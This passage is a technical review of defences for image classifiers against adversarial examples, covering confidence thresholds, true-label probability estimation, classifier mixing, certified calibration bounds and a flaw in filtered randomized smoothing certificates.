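The new method did much better than adversarial training on unaltered images and on attacks under the two norms not used in training, but slightly worse on the kind of attack used in training. Only the new method handled inputs far from the data. When an attack started from random noise and tried to raise the confidence, the new method's threshold rejected every result, while the adversarially trained network accepted 72.5%.

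Networks trained this way are unusually hard to attack, which makes the measurements less reliable. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining all attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the same step raised it only from 52.1% to 56.0%. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues later tried stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that refused at most 5% of correct predictions. On accepted inputs, the confidence-calibrated network's accuracy fell from 51.7% under a standard attack to 34.2% under a stronger one. The accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

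### The probability of the true label

If two predictions both have confidence 0.95 and only one is correct, a confidence threshold can't separate them, but the probability the classifier assigns to the true label can, since it is 0.95 for the correct prediction and at most 0.05 for the wrong one. Pang and colleagues prove more generally that, among predictions with confidence above one half, the true label's probability is above one half for every correct prediction and below one half for every wrong one.

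An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 53.6% accuracy under attack. Refusing predictions below a confidence threshold raised this to 57.2%. A threshold on the probability the network assigned to the true label would have raised it to 88.8%, but computing that probability requires knowing the label.

Pang and colleagues therefore train a second output, A, to estimate the true label's probability divided by the confidence. The ideal value of A is 1 for a correct prediction and less than 1 for a wrong one. Multiplying the confidence by A gives an estimate of the true label's probability. They prove that if A is within h of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − 2h), this estimate is above one half for correct predictions and below one half for wrong ones. With h = 0.1, the confidence must be above 0.556.

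This theorem assumes most of what a user would want to establish. For a wrong prediction with confidence 0.95, the ideal value of A is at most 0.053. A can therefore be within 0.1 of the ideal only if it is below 0.153, which means it has in effect already identified the error. An attacker can also try to change A, and no one can check A's accuracy on a new input without the true label.

The measured gains are small. Under the standard attack, the extra output raised accuracy on accepted inputs from 57.3% to 58.2% for an adversarially trained network, and from 51.7% to 53.9% for a confidence-calibrated one. Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks that target the prediction and the extra output together, and their method still did better than the alternatives they compared it with.

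### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A system can also take a weighted average of the probabilities from two networks, an ordinary one that is more accurate on unaltered inputs and a robust one that is harder to attack. Suppose the robust network has weight w and, throughout a ball, gives class j a probability at least m higher than any other class. The ordinary network can give another class a probability at most 1 higher than class j. In the average, class j then leads by at least wm − (1 − w), which is positive if m > (1 − w)/w.

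With w = 0.8, a lead of more than 0.25 for the robust network's top class is enough, whatever the ordinary network predicts. A certificate that the robust network gives class j a probability above 0.625 throughout the ball would prove such a lead. If w is one half or less, no lead is large enough. The average can therefore be proved stable, but any gain in accuracy has to be measured. That gain depends on the robust network being less confident where it is wrong, because the ordinary network can change the result only where the robust network's lead is small.

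### Certified calibration

A system that refers low-confidence cases to a person needs its confidence scores to stay reliable under attack. Operators may also monitor a model's calibration and withdraw the model if calibration worsens, so an attacker could force a shutdown without changing any predicted class. Emde and colleagues look for guarantees against such attacks. They start from certificates that, within a given radius of each input, the predicted class can't change and its confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

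One measure is the top-label Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its correctness, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attacker within the radius can't change which predictions are right, so the score is worst when every right prediction has confidence l and every wrong one has confidence u.

Suppose a right prediction has confidence 0.9 and limits of 0.7 and 0.97, and a wrong one has confidence 0.6 and limits of 0.4 and 0.8. The score is 0.185 without an attack and at most 0.365 with one. This upper bound is proved, and the limits alone can't give a smaller one. If the worst-case score is B, the share of all predictions that are wrong and that an attacker can raise to confidence p or more is at most B/p².

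The expected calibration error is harder to bound. The usual estimate sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, with bins of width 0.1, an attacker might be able to move the confidence of one correct prediction between 0.52 and 0.9, and that of one wrong prediction between 0.5 and 0.58. The Brier score is worst when these confidences are 0.52 and 0.58. Both predictions are then in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the calibration error is only 0.05. Moving the correct prediction to 0.9 puts the two in different bins and raises the calibration error to 0.34.

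Emde and colleagues therefore choose the confidences and the bins together by solving a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They solve it only approximately, so the result is an estimate of the worst case on a given data set, not a proved limit.

### Smoothing that discards uncertain copies

Abstention can also happen inside randomized smoothing. A filtered classifier discards the noisy copies that the base classifier labels with low confidence and takes a majority vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the resulting vote share into the usual radius formula can produce false certificates.

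Suppose the filter discards nine copies in ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. That class gets the votes of only 9% of all copies. The usual proof limits how fast a class's share of all copies can change as the input moves. It doesn't apply to the share among the remaining copies, because the number of remaining copies also changes.

Khilji and colleagues give an example with one input coordinate and σ = 1. The base classifier predicts one class to the left of 0 and the other to the right, and the filter keeps a noisy copy only if it is more than 1 from 0. At −0.1, the filter keeps 18.4% of all copies for the left class and 13.6% for the right. The left class therefore gets 57.6% of the kept copies, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19. But the filtered classifier changes its prediction at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

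The solution is to count the discarded copies in the total. If s₁ and s₂ are the two leading classes' shares of all copies, the filtered classifier provably keeps its prediction within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂)), which is exactly 0.1 in the example. Khilji and colleagues also prove that, for an arbitrary filter, the share among the remaining copies can't guarantee any positive radius by itself. It can if the filter keeps a convex region of inputs, but a confidence filter often keeps separate regions for different classes.

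The code released with AuditVotes, a certification method from 2026, contained this mistake because it used the share among the remaining copies. Khilji and colleagues ran the code on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, with a confidence threshold of 0.9. The table shows the share of images with a correct prediction and a computed ℓ₂ radius above 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
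|---|---|---|
| Filter, released formula | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Filter, valid formula | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Ordinary smoothing without a filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The difference between the first two rows is the images whose robustness is unproven, some of which may still be robust. To look for false certificates, Khilji and colleagues attacked 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 of them, they found a point inside the released radius where the filtered classifier predicts a different class, and confirmed each case with fresh samples.

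Even with the valid formula, the filter certified fewer images than ordinary smoothing. It discarded about half of all copies on CIFAR-10, which lowers every class's share of the total. Khilji and colleagues also tested a different filter, designed to let them prove a tighter bound on its effect. At radius 0.2, they certified 892 of 2,000 images with that bound and 725 with the general formula, while ordinary smoothing certified 948. When they compared nine confidence thresholds for the AuditVotes model, using no filter worked best.
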